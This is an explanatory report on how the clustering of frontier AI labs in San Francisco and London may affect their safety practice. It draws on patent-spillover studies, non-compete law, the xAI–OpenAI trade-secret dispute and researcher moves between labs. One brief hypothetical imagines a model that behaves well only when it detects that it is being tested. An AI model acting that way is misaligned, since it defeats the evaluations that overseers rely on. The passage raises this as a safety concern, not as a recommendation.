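# The Geographic Concentration of Frontier AI Development and Its Effects on Safety Practice

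## Where frontier AI is built and what nearness could change

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, a large supply of electricity and a fairly small number of people who know how. The few companies that manage this are called frontier labs, and several of the best known have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. Economists would call the area a hub, a city or metropolitan area where many organisations in the same field work close together.

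A frontier lab also decides how thoroughly to test a model before release, whether to delay the release, how to guard the model against theft and what to report when something goes wrong. These decisions make up its safety practice. Staff at neighbouring labs can change jobs without moving house and may hear about each other's plans from friends, so nearness could affect safety practice, for better or worse. Few researchers have measured this effect directly, and most claims about it rest on single episodes or on inference from other industries.

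### The labs and the organisations around them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both headquartered in San Francisco (Richter, 2026, *Tech, Science, Social Media Jobs in San Francisco & Silicon Valley Plunge*). Google is in Mountain View, about 35 miles to the south-east, and Meta, in Menlo Park, and xAI, in Palo Alto, are between the two cities. Google's main AI lab, Google DeepMind, started in London and is still headquartered there, and it also has a large group of researchers in Mountain View. OpenAI and Anthropic have research staff in London too. In China, Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai and ByteDance are based in Beijing.

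The labs depend on other organisations for chips and computing power, and some of them let outside evaluators test their models or examine their safety practice.

| Role | Organisation | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Hsinchu, Taiwan |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | Seattle |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft | Redmond, near Seattle |
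| Cloud computing | Google | Mountain View |
| Evaluation | METR, Redwood Research | Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco |
| Evaluation | UK AI Security Institute | London |

### How concentrated the industry is

At the end of 2025, companies in the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 91% of the market value of the world's private generative-AI companies worth over $1 billion. No other city had more than 2%. Jain (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, calculated these shares by taking 97 such companies from the records of the data firm CB Insights, assigning each to a city and adding up their valuations.

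This figure depends on Jain's method, which credits a company's whole value to its headquarters. All of OpenAI's $500 billion therefore counts towards the Bay Area, even though some of its staff work in London and its computing takes place in other states. Jain excludes public companies, so the Bay Area's total omits Google and Meta, and London's omits Google DeepMind. Jain also excludes private companies that earn most of their revenue outside AI. One of these is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which trains its own large models and had a valuation of $300 billion. Including ByteDance would lower the Bay Area's share to about three quarters, by a rough calculation from Jain's totals. Removing OpenAI instead would leave the share near 85%. Jain warns that some valuations are out of date and that some companies are probably listed under the wrong city.

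A measure based on company value mostly reflects two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the spring of 2026, they were together worth nearly $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco, AI capital of the world, is an economic laggard*. San Francisco's 91 other private AI companies worth over $1 billion each had a combined value of $600 billion.

The share is lower for venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. The Bay Area took 52% of the world total for AI in 2024, or nearly $70 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Bay Area captures 52% of global AI funding* (2025). Egan (2026), San Francisco's chief economist, puts the city's share of American AI venture capital at 60% for 2023 to 2025, again by the recipient's headquarters. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* counts deals instead of dollars, and gives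 53% of venture deals for AI startups to a group of 28 metropolitan areas outside the Bay Area. The Bay Area can still receive most of the money because a few of its companies raise enormous sums.

British AI funding is similarly concentrated in London. Companies there raised 98% of it in the first half of 2026, and five companies accounted for 84% of the national total, according to London Business News' *Out of every $100 invested in British AI, $98 went to London*. A company headquartered in London can spend that money on computers anywhere.

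AI research and employment are spread more widely. In *The geography of AI*, a Brookings Institution report, Muro and Liu (2021) compared 384 American metropolitan areas on seven indicators: federal research grants, federal contracts, papers at two leading AI conferences, patents, companies, job postings that ask for AI skills, and job profiles that list them. The San Francisco and San Jose areas together had about a quarter of the papers, patents and companies. With 13 other metropolitan areas, including New York, Boston and Seattle, they accounted for about two thirds of the country's AI activity.

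The study predates ChatGPT and covers AI work of every kind, including fraud detection at banks, so it describes a much larger industry than the handful of companies training frontier models. A later edition, Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), used 14 measures and found 13% of AI job postings in the Bay Area, with a modest spread to other regions. Its count of postings gives equal weight to a job installing a chatbot in Ohio and a job training the underlying model in San Francisco.

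The number of people who do frontier work is harder to find. American statistics have no official category for AI, as Richter points out, and AI hiring is small compared with the region's total payroll. Employment in professional, scientific and technical services in San Francisco and San Mateo County fell by 35,500 between June 2022 and August 2026, even as the labs grew.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The list is not exhaustive, because the research organisation Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. A model counts for a country if at least one author belongs to an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Not every notable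 model is a frontier model, and the total counts small and very large models equally.

In the same data, companies based in the Bay Area released 48 of the year's 95 notable models, or about half, provided that no model appears twice. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3 and Nvidia 2. Google's 12 include DeepMind's models. Britain has only one model in the country count, which suggests that Epoch AI's records attribute most of DeepMind's output to the United States, regardless of how much of the work its London staff did.

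The Bay Area's share ranges from 13% to 91% depending on what one counts, and the larger figures come from adding up money by the location of company headquarters. For safety practice, it would be more useful to know how many of the people who train and test frontier models can easily meet one another, but none of these measures shows that.

### Why firms cluster

Economists usually give three reasons why firms in the same trade cluster, and trace them to Alfred Marshall's 1890 description of English industrial towns. One is shared labour, which lowers the risk for both workers and employers. A specialist in training large models can leave one Bay Area employer for another without moving house or changing their children's school, and a new lab can hire experienced people within weeks.

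Firms also gather to share suppliers. In AI, this explanation fits investors and lawyers who know the business well, but it fits hardware poorly, since San Francisco's labs train on chips made mostly in Taiwan. Some evidence suggests that capital attracts firms. London Business News cites work by the economists Jun Chen and Michael Ewens on an American rule that restricted banks from investing in venture capital. The rule did the most harm to regions that already had little venture capital, and startups moved away from the affected states.

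The remaining reason is knowledge spillover, where useful knowledge passes from one organisation to another without a sale or a licence. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people have never written down. Muro and Liu use it to explain why new technologies tend to stay near the place of the original advances at first, since people there exchange what they call "sticky information" in person. The work spreads out later, as the methods reach manuals and products. Economists who study patents have also found that inventors are more productive in larger clusters.

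If this is right, secrecy should make personal contact more valuable. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. Engineers who want to know how a rival solved a problem cannot look it up, so they have more reason to ask or hire someone who knows.

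However, location alone does not prove that nearness is useful. The Bay Area had chip companies in the late 1950s, and its universities and investors grew alongside them. A lab may be founded there today only because earlier firms left money and staff in the area.

### City, building and office

Jain's definition of the Bay Area includes everything within about an hour's travel. People that far apart can change employers without moving and can meet for dinner, but they have to plan it. The labs may be closer together than this. Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, reports that a single San Francisco district accounts for a quarter of the office space that AI companies are seeking in the United States. The figure comes from VTS, a company that sells software to landlords, and includes space that companies may never lease.

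People from separate organisations in the same building can meet with less planning. They share a lift and a kitchen, and they ask each other questions over coffee that seem too minor to email. Each organisation still has its own locked door and computer systems.

An evaluator who works in a lab's office can ask an engineer what an odd test result means and get an answer within a minute, and she may overhear that a launch date has moved. She probably also has a login to internal systems and a contract that sets out what she may publish. Because physical presence usually comes with this formal access, its effect is difficult to isolate. An evaluator in another country with the same login and contract would have most of the same access without being nearby, so comparing the two would be a fair test of what physical presence adds.

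### How nearness might help safety, or harm it

Suppose a researcher discovers that her company's model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The company may not want to publish this. She might still tell a friend at a rival lab, if she has known him for years and trusts him to use the warning discreetly. Without that trust, the rival lab might learn of the problem late or not at all.

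Nearness also helps people share tacit knowledge. When a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have set up the task badly. Telling the difference takes experience, which people acquire most easily by working beside someone who already has it. A hub also makes recruitment easier, since an evaluator in Berkeley can hire someone who has trained models at a lab across the bay. Evaluators near a lab can also more easily visit it, see material that it will not send outside, and question the people who built the system.

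But the same channels also carry commercially useful information. The friend who hears about the failed test may also hear how the model was trained so cheaply, and he may tell his next employer. Leaks like this speed up imitation. If rivals can copy an advance within weeks, the lab that made it has a smaller lead and may feel less able to stop for more testing.

Close contact can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Even without bribery, an overseer can drift towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees, which is known as capture. An evaluator who has friends at the lab and may want a job there could find it awkward to write a damaging report.

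Another worry is that concentration makes people think alike. Muro and Liu urged the Bay Area's AI companies to move some of their staff and investment elsewhere, partly to "reduce groupthink". But none of their seven indicators measures how alike people think, and the passage is mainly about racial bias in algorithms and the lack of diversity in the workforce. *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the study more strongly, as a warning that concentration makes the industry "too insular". Labs that recruit from one social circle could plausibly test for the same dangers and overlook the same others. The Brookings study gives researchers a reason to look for this effect on safety, but it provides no evidence that it has happened.

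Finally, a hub can be a single point of failure. San Francisco lies in an earthquake zone, and a disaster there could disrupt several labs and their evaluators at the same time. A successful espionage campaign against one small community could also disrupt them all.

### Four questions for each case

These arguments support opposite conclusions, and general reasoning cannot establish which effect is larger. In a particular case, such as a researcher changing labs or an evaluator working inside one, four questions help separate what people observed from what they assume.

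1. What passed between the organisations? It could be a person, a testing method, a warning or a trade secret. "Knowledge" is too vague an answer, since a lab may gain from a new test and lose from a leaked training method.

2. Did the exchange need physical nearness? If the same thing passed just as well between San Francisco and London, or by way of a published paper, then geography does not explain it. Co-location could still have made it quicker, and that is worth recording separately.

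3. Did safety practice change? A new test, a delayed release or a rewritten safety framework (the policy in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) would count. Friendly meetings would not. Even where a change followed, the lab might have made it anyway, because of a new law or an accident.

4. At what cost? An evaluator may gain access and lose independence, and two labs may improve their tests while each learns how to catch up with the other. The cost may also fall on people outside the hub, for example if researchers elsewhere never hear of a danger that everyone in San Francisco already knows about.

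## What studies of inventors show about nearness

Economists have studied for decades whether knowledge needs physical nearness to spread, mostly by using patents. Companies that apply for an American patent must by law list the earlier inventions they know of. If a chip firm in San Jose cites a patent from a firm in Palo Alto, some knowledge has probably passed between them. Citations are imperfect evidence of this, partly because patent examiners add some of their own, but they are consistent with what inventors report in surveys about whose work they learned from.

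It is much harder to show that nearness caused the citation. Firms that work on similar problems often settle in the same place, and they might cite each other just as much if they were far apart. So researchers look for cases where something unrelated to the work changed how often people met or who lived near whom.

### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location records to estimate how often workers from different firms met. The records ran from September 2016 to November 2017 and covered about a fifth of American smartphone users. They counted a phone's owner as working in an office building if the phone sent signals from there in at least 20 different hours of a month. They found about 51,500 such workers at patent-filing firms within 50 miles of Stanford University, an area that includes San Francisco.

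The researchers counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes of the same half hour in the same map square, about 150 metres across. This measure is rough, because two people in the same square may never have spoken. Even so, firms whose workers met more often also cited each other more often.

That could be a matter of choice. An engineer who reads an interesting patent may invite its inventor to lunch, and then the citation has caused the meeting. To get round this, Atkin and colleagues used the firms' neighbours:

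1. Take two firms, such as Apple and Google, and find the other companies within a kilometre of each.
2. Pair Apple's neighbours with Google's, and keep only pairs from unconnected industries, which never cite each other's patents and barely trade with each other. A caterer next to Apple and a maker of medical devices next to Google might qualify.
3. Measure how often workers from these neighbouring companies end up in the same place. The caterer's staff have no technical reason to meet the device maker's, so if they often do, the likely cause is the layout of roads, homes and restaurants.
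4. Ignore any of these meetings within five kilometres of Apple's or Google's offices. Either firm might have picked its site to be near the other's favourite café, or the café might have opened to serve them both.
5. Use the neighbours' meetings to predict how often Apple and Google workers run into each other, and check whether pairs of firms with a higher predicted rate cite each other more.

The economists also compared firms that were equally far apart and had similar kinds of workers. The headquarters of Apple, Google and Intel, for example, are all roughly the same distance from one another. If people who work near Apple and Google tend to go out in Palo Alto, while people who work near Intel tend to go out in San Jose, then Apple's staff will meet Google's more often than Intel's.

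Atkin and colleagues estimate by this method that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its firms by about 8%. The estimate did not change when they accounted for people who had switched jobs between each pair of firms, so job moves alone do not explain it. In a simpler comparison, the apparent effect of distance shrank by about 60% once they accounted for meetings, so much of the benefit of being close seems to come from meeting people.

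Atkin and colleagues then examined whether the useful meetings were planned. Business lunches mostly happen in working hours, so they analysed the neighbours' daytime meetings separately from those at night and at weekends. If planned meetings explained the result, the two estimates should have differed, but they did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that chance encounters spread knowledge. They suspect that most of these encounters are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who meet in a coffee queue, rather than between strangers.

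It is unclear whether the meetings spread more knowledge overall or only changed whose work a firm drew on. The method compares pairs of firms, so it cannot fully separate the two. The effect may also be weaker in other cities, since Silicon Valley is known for its sociable engineers.

### When an inventor dies

*Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück, 2023) instead examines what happens in a place when an inventor there dies. It uses 1,621 American patents on which exactly one inventor died between the application and the grant. Each patent had at least one surviving co-inventor, and all the survivors lived in other cities. Because co-inventors share the same invention, its quality and subject cannot explain why people in one inventor's city cite it more than people in another's.

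The patent received 26% fewer citations within 20 miles of the dead inventor's home than within 20 miles of the surviving co-inventors' homes. The gap shrank with distance and over time, and the economists found no significant effect beyond 150 miles.

The inventors who died were older on average than the survivors, which might have affected how much contact they had with others. Balsmeier and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 722 patents whose inventor had died at 60 or younger. The dead and surviving inventors in this group had almost the same average age, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the main one. The loss is small in absolute terms, since the average inventor in the full sample drew only 3.4 citations from within 20 miles.

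People made less use of an invention when nobody who had worked on it lived nearby, even though the text of these patents was equally available in every city. Publication evidently does not fully replace personal contact, and the same may be true of a published safety test whose designers work on another continent.

### Cluster size and Kodak's decline

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, studied whether inventors become more productive when more people in their field work in the same city. He followed 109,846 American inventors between 1971 and 2007, all from the top tenth by number of patents. He defined a cluster as the inventors in one city and one research field, such as computer science in Seattle.

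Part of Moretti's evidence comes from Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film. By 2007, Kodak had 84% fewer inventors there, and Rochester's high-tech cluster had shrunk by 49% relative to those elsewhere. This was a natural experiment, because the cause had nothing to do with Rochester itself. Moretti found that the output of Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography fell by about a fifth compared with that of inventors in other cities. He followed the same people throughout, so the departure of the best inventors cannot explain the drop.

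Using the full sample, Moretti estimated that the elasticity of patents per inventor with respect to cluster size is 0.0676. A cluster twice as large therefore goes with about 4.8% more patents per inventor each year (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048). He also calculated that if inventors in each field were spread evenly across American cities, the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year, and computer scientists in the San Francisco and Silicon Valley area would each produce about 23% fewer.

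The Rochester result does not fit this elasticity well. By the same formula, halving the number of inventors in a cluster should reduce each remaining inventor's output by about 4.5%, but the output of Rochester's remaining inventors fell by around 20%. A sudden collapse may do more harm than a gradual decline, or Kodak's fall may have hurt other local firms in ways that had little to do with knowledge, such as by removing a large customer.

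The elasticity also has a more serious problem. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, published in the American Economic Review in July, Wiebe (2026) found errors in two tests that Moretti had used to argue that larger clusters cause higher output. One test followed inventors who moved between cities, but its model did not use the change in cluster size that came with the move. When Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared. The other test used the growth of firms' laboratories in other cities to predict growth in the local cluster. Moretti's code had not sorted the data by city, so it calculated differences between cities instead of changes within each one. After Wiebe corrected this, the result was no longer statistically significant.

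Cluster size may still have an effect. Wiebe points out that mistakes in the records of who moved could hide it. None of the ten problems he lists in his post *Moretti replication published in AER* is specifically about the Kodak comparison. But without support from the two tests that failed, the elasticity may only reflect other factors, such as subsidies that attract inventors to a city and also help them patent more.

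Wiebe's appendix gives more reasons to doubt the numbers. Moretti's code produced a slightly different dataset every time it ran, and a stable version gives an elasticity of 0.0588, or 4.2% for a doubling of cluster size. Wiebe also found that patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, perhaps because big firms file weak patents to use in lawsuits. His estimates of the national loss from spreading inventors evenly range from 9% to 35%, depending on how much the elasticity varies with cluster size, and in all of them he assumes that the elasticity is causal.

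Murata and Nakajima (2026), however, use a method based on state taxes and report in *Marshall meets Bartik* that when top inventors arrive in a place, the inventors already living there produce more. Overall, the evidence that personal contact spreads knowledge is still stronger than the evidence that each inventor produces more in a bigger hub.

### Shared buildings and empty offices

Contact also seems to matter within a single building. In *Proximate (Co-)Working* (2024), Roche and colleagues studied start-ups in a large co-working space where chance determined which firms were close together, so friends could not choose to be neighbours. According to a review of this research by Gaetani, Huang and colleagues, *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* (2025), firms placed near each other exchanged more knowledge, and the effect came from how often their people socialised.

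The same review describes two experiments with mixed results. When a French research institution moved its laboratories, scientists who became neighbours were more likely to start working together, but collaborators who were moved apart did not stop. This suggests that people may need to be near each other to start collaborating but can continue from a distance. At an academic conference, Lane and colleagues arranged random face-to-face encounters between scientists. Those with moderately similar interests went on to collaborate more, while those in the same field collaborated less because of rivalry. Researchers at competing AI labs often work on nearly the same problems, so they may resemble the scientists in the same field, though they could still learn from each other without collaborating.

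Gaetani and colleagues studied the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were kept apart but gained better tools for talking online. They scored every American patent application from 2011 to 2021 for novelty by counting pairs of words that had not appeared together in any earlier patent since 1976. Before the pandemic, densely populated places produced the most novel inventions. This advantage, which economists call a density premium, fell by between 18.5% and 22.9% in 2020 and 2021.

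The advantage of dense places in total patents did not change significantly, and neither did the novelty of a typical patent. The fall was limited to the most unusual inventions. Gaetani and colleagues think that people can plan most exchanges of ideas and hold them online, while the most original work depends on conversations nobody would think to arrange. When they accounted for the drop in visits to offices and restaurants, the estimated fall became one to two thirds smaller. The rest is unexplained, and the pandemic changed many other things about people's lives and work.

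For AI safety, this would mean that researchers can share an established test through documents and video calls, while a new worry about model behavior that nobody has yet turned into a test might depend more on chance conversations to spread.

### Whether safety knowledge spreads as easily

All of this research is about invention, and patent records rarely show caution. If a lab delays a model by two months because a neighbouring lab told it about a dangerous model behaviour, the delay produces nothing to patent. None of these studies separates knowledge that makes a product safer from knowledge that makes it more powerful, so they cannot show whether the two spread equally well.

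Safety knowledge may spread more easily. A researcher who warns a friend that a certain test gives false reassurance does her employer little harm, and the employer may be glad if other labs avoid an accident that would embarrass the whole industry. But if she explains how to halve the cost of training, she gives away a commercial advantage and may break her contract. Safety researchers in Berkeley and London also share offices with people from other organisations, which gives them more chances to talk.

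On the other hand, the lab that receives the knowledge has to use it. Engineers will want to try a cheaper training method because it saves money straight away, whereas a better safety test takes up staff time and may delay a launch. Labs may also keep quiet about their failures for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. Safety knowledge could therefore be easier to give away and still have less effect.

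Publication makes the comparison harder. Suppose labs publish most of their safety findings and keep their training methods secret. A lab in London or Beijing can then read the safety findings without meeting anyone, and distance mainly keeps it from hearing gossip about training. Nearness would then mostly spread capability, even if safety knowledge spreads more widely overall. The study of inventors' deaths suggests that this argument has limits, since people used even public inventions more when an inventor lived nearby.

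Some knowledge also belongs in both categories. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also makes the model easier to sell.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a lab far from any other will take 24 months to build a model with a dangerous skill and 24 months to prepare the safeguards for that skill. If the lab moved to a hub, its staff would pick up ideas from neighbours. Each capability idea would bring the dangerous skill forward by one month, and each safety idea would bring the safeguards forward by two.

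| Ideas picked up from neighbours | Dangerous skill appears | Safeguards ready | Safeguards are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 24 | On time |
| 6 capability, 4 safety | Month 18 | Month 16 | 2 months early |
| 6 capability, 3 safety | Month 18 | Month 18 | On time |
| 6 capability, 2 safety | Month 18 | Month 20 | 2 months late |
| 12 capability, 4 safety | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months late |

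With these values, the lab breaks even when it picks up one safety idea for every two capability ideas. The hub makes the lab safer if the ratio of safety ideas to capability ideas is higher than that, and more dangerous if it is lower. The last row has the same ratio as the row above it but twice as much contact, and the delay doubles. More contact increases the size of the hub's effect but doesn't change whether the effect is good or bad.

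Suppose nearness brings a lab *s* safety ideas and *c* capability ideas. If each safety idea saves *b* months on safeguards and each capability idea brings the danger forward by *a* months, the lab gains *bs* − *ac* months of margin. This is positive only when *s*/*c* is greater than *a*/*b*. The studies of inventors help estimate how much knowledge passes between neighbours in total, but they give no value for *s*/*c*, and nobody can read *a* or *b* from a patent.

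The example also covers only the lab. In the third row, the safeguards are ready on time, but the dangerous skill still appears six months sooner than it would have without the hub, so governments and the public have six months less to prepare.

A researcher could estimate the ratio by following one new, unpublished safety test and one new, unpublished training method, and recording how long each took to reach labs in the same city and labs abroad. The labs would have to reveal when they learned of each, which they have little reason to do for a method taken from a rival.

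## Researchers who move between labs

Job moves are easier to trace than most other ways knowledge passes between frontier labs. When a researcher changes labs, outsiders can see who left, where they went and roughly when, even if neither lab reveals what the researcher knew.

A researcher who resigns still remembers what she learned, even though she has to leave her files behind. She may know that her old team spent four months on a training method that failed, or that one of its safety tests made models look safer than they were. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and it can save her new employer months of work even if she copies no code.

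Employers have two main legal ways to limit what departing researchers share with a new lab. A confidentiality agreement bars a researcher from sharing trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. A non-compete clause bars her from working for a competitor for a set period, often a year. Non-competes are easier to enforce because a company can find out that a former employee has joined a rival but will struggle to find out what she shared there.

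### California's rule on non-competes

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since January 2024, state law has also voided non-competes that employees signed outside California.

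Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the belt of computer firms around Boston. The regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to culture: Californian engineers changed jobs freely and shared what they knew, while engineers in Massachusetts stayed with large, secretive firms. Gilson thought the law produced the culture. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes, so an engineer who left for a competitor risked a long spell out of work.

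Gilson also explained why companies would be unlikely to create the Californian system on their own. Each wants to keep its own staff and hire from the others, so each would use non-competes if it could, and all of them would lose the flow of ideas between firms. California's legislators had ruled out non-competes long before the state had an electronics industry.

Comparing Boston with Silicon Valley cannot prove much, since the two regions differ in many other ways. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) had better evidence, from a monthly government survey of American households. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in other Californian computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law matters and that Silicon Valley's culture is not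 the whole explanation. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although the same law covered them, so the law seems to allow frequent job changes without being enough to cause them.

The same economists pointed out that a company has less reason to invest in new knowledge if its staff can take it to a competitor. They expected the benefits of staff moving between companies to outweigh this drawback in computing, where nobody knows in advance which design will win, but not in most other industries.

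California's ban on non-competes applies equally in San Francisco and San Diego, so within the state, being close to other labs only lets researchers change jobs without moving house. London is far away and also has different law. English courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

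### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

A Californian lab that loses staff to a rival has to rely mainly on trade secret law. xAI tried this after eight of its engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. It sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, in August and OpenAI in September.

xAI's accusations against the eight varied widely. It alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own laptop. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes weaker claims against the others. Two had kept work chats on their own devices, and one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two more of taking anything. It argued that OpenAI had orchestrated the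 departures to obtain its secrets.

OpenAI denied this. In its answer to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it makes all new employees agree not to bring in confidential information from previous employers. It added that xAI's own founders had come from competitors, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li after xAI won a temporary court order against him, so he never worked there.

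Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they changed jobs but had not described any misconduct by OpenAI. Li and Fraiture had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they allegedly took files, but xAI did not claim that OpenAI had received the files or made a job depend on them.

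Tishler (2026), a lawyer, explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the ruling follows from California's policy on non-competes. Courts in many other states accept a theory called inevitable disclosure, which lets a company sue on the ground that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that he is bound to use its secrets. A California court rejected the theory in 2002, reasoning that it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. Tishler also notes that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The court order had kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI could not plausibly argue that he had used its secrets there.

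Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint and refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new version centred on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and wanted to learn the methods used for xAI's Grok 4. In its earlier *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI had denied that the presentation took place.

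On 15 June, Lin dismissed this version too and did not let xAI amend it again. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* sets out her reasoning. OpenAI's continued interest in Li could count as encouragement only if its engineers knew, or had reason to know, that he was giving away trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", which required several assumptions:

1. Li showed the slide or read the word aloud.
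2. The engineers took "confidential" to refer to xAI's information, when it could have meant Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.
3. They also realised that the material was a trade secret and was more than merely sensitive.

Each step had an innocent explanation, and xAI offered no facts to rule those explanations out. Lin also held that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret just by hearing it, because acquisition takes some active conduct. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her calling questions about a candidate's previous work "a routine part of the hiring process". She reasoned that if such questions were enough, employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked them.

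Under this ruling, a lab may hire several people from one rival within weeks, ask them in interviews what they worked on, and give them similar work. It would take a much greater risk if it asked for files, made a job offer depend on secrets, or used code that it knew a new employee had stolen. The employee remains personally liable. Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that xAI's separate suit accuses Li of theft and that he denies it.

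The legal position could still change. xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Apple had sued OpenAI three days earlier, alleging more active conduct, including that a former engineer used an unreturned laptop to get back into Apple's network and download files. OpenAI replied that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight*.

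Lin also judged only what xAI had alleged. Nobody searched OpenAI's systems to find out whether xAI's methods had reached them, and Tishler doubts that a search would be easy. A competitor that steals a customer list will eventually call the customers, but outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which methods were used to train it.

### Who moved in 2025 and 2026

The most complete list is Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), which has 27 publicly reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Software compiled it from news reports and other public pages, and Keenable does not verify the results. The list also leaves out people not well known enough to make the news. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* independently reports four of the moves below: those of Gross (whom it identifies only by his job), Shazeer, Jumper and Weng.

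| Researcher | Left | Joined | Reported | Worked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | OpenAI | Meta | June 2025 | Zurich |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Meta | June 2025 | Bay Area |
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence | Meta | Mid-2025 | Bay Area |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | June 2026 | Bay Area |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | June 2026 | London |
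| Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | June 2026 | London |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | July 2026 | Bay Area |

Twelve of the 27 moves Keenable lists were from OpenAI to Meta in 2025. Most of these researchers could probably keep their homes, because the two headquarters are close together. But at least six of the 27 moves began in Zurich or London, so researchers also change labs when there is no rival headquarters nearby.

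Money is one reason researchers change labs. Meta reportedly offered some leading researchers $200 million to $500 million in 2025, and an offer of that size can outweigh the trouble of moving to another country. Researchers may also be able to change labs without relocating. OpenAI announced its Zurich office when it hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai from Google DeepMind's office there in December 2024, and Anthropic already had researchers in London when Jumper joined. Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence and the freedom to choose their own technical approach.

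Proximity still played some part in the Zurich moves. The three men had worked side by side at Google DeepMind and changed employers together twice in about six months. A lab that hires a whole group also gets the group's shared habits and shorthand, which one recruit could not bring alone. Pay can therefore draw researchers between labs that are not near each other, but it may work best on people who already work close together.

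### What employers gain from hiring

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), the largest study of these flows, examines whether companies become more productive when they hire AI workers from firms that employ many of them. It uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identifies about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in job titles and descriptions. It then traces moves from 15,964 employers to American public companies.

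For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from, weighted by how many AI workers came from each. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 10% of the staff worked on AI and one from a firm where 2% did, its score would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. They compared this score with the company's sales, after accounting for its materials, capital and labour.

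Doubling the score was associated with about 0.35% more sales (an elasticity of about 0.005; 2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035). This is small, but AI workers made up only 0.2% of the workforce. Wang and colleagues calculate that, relative to the size of that workforce, the effect is two to three times as large as earlier economists found for IT workers in general.

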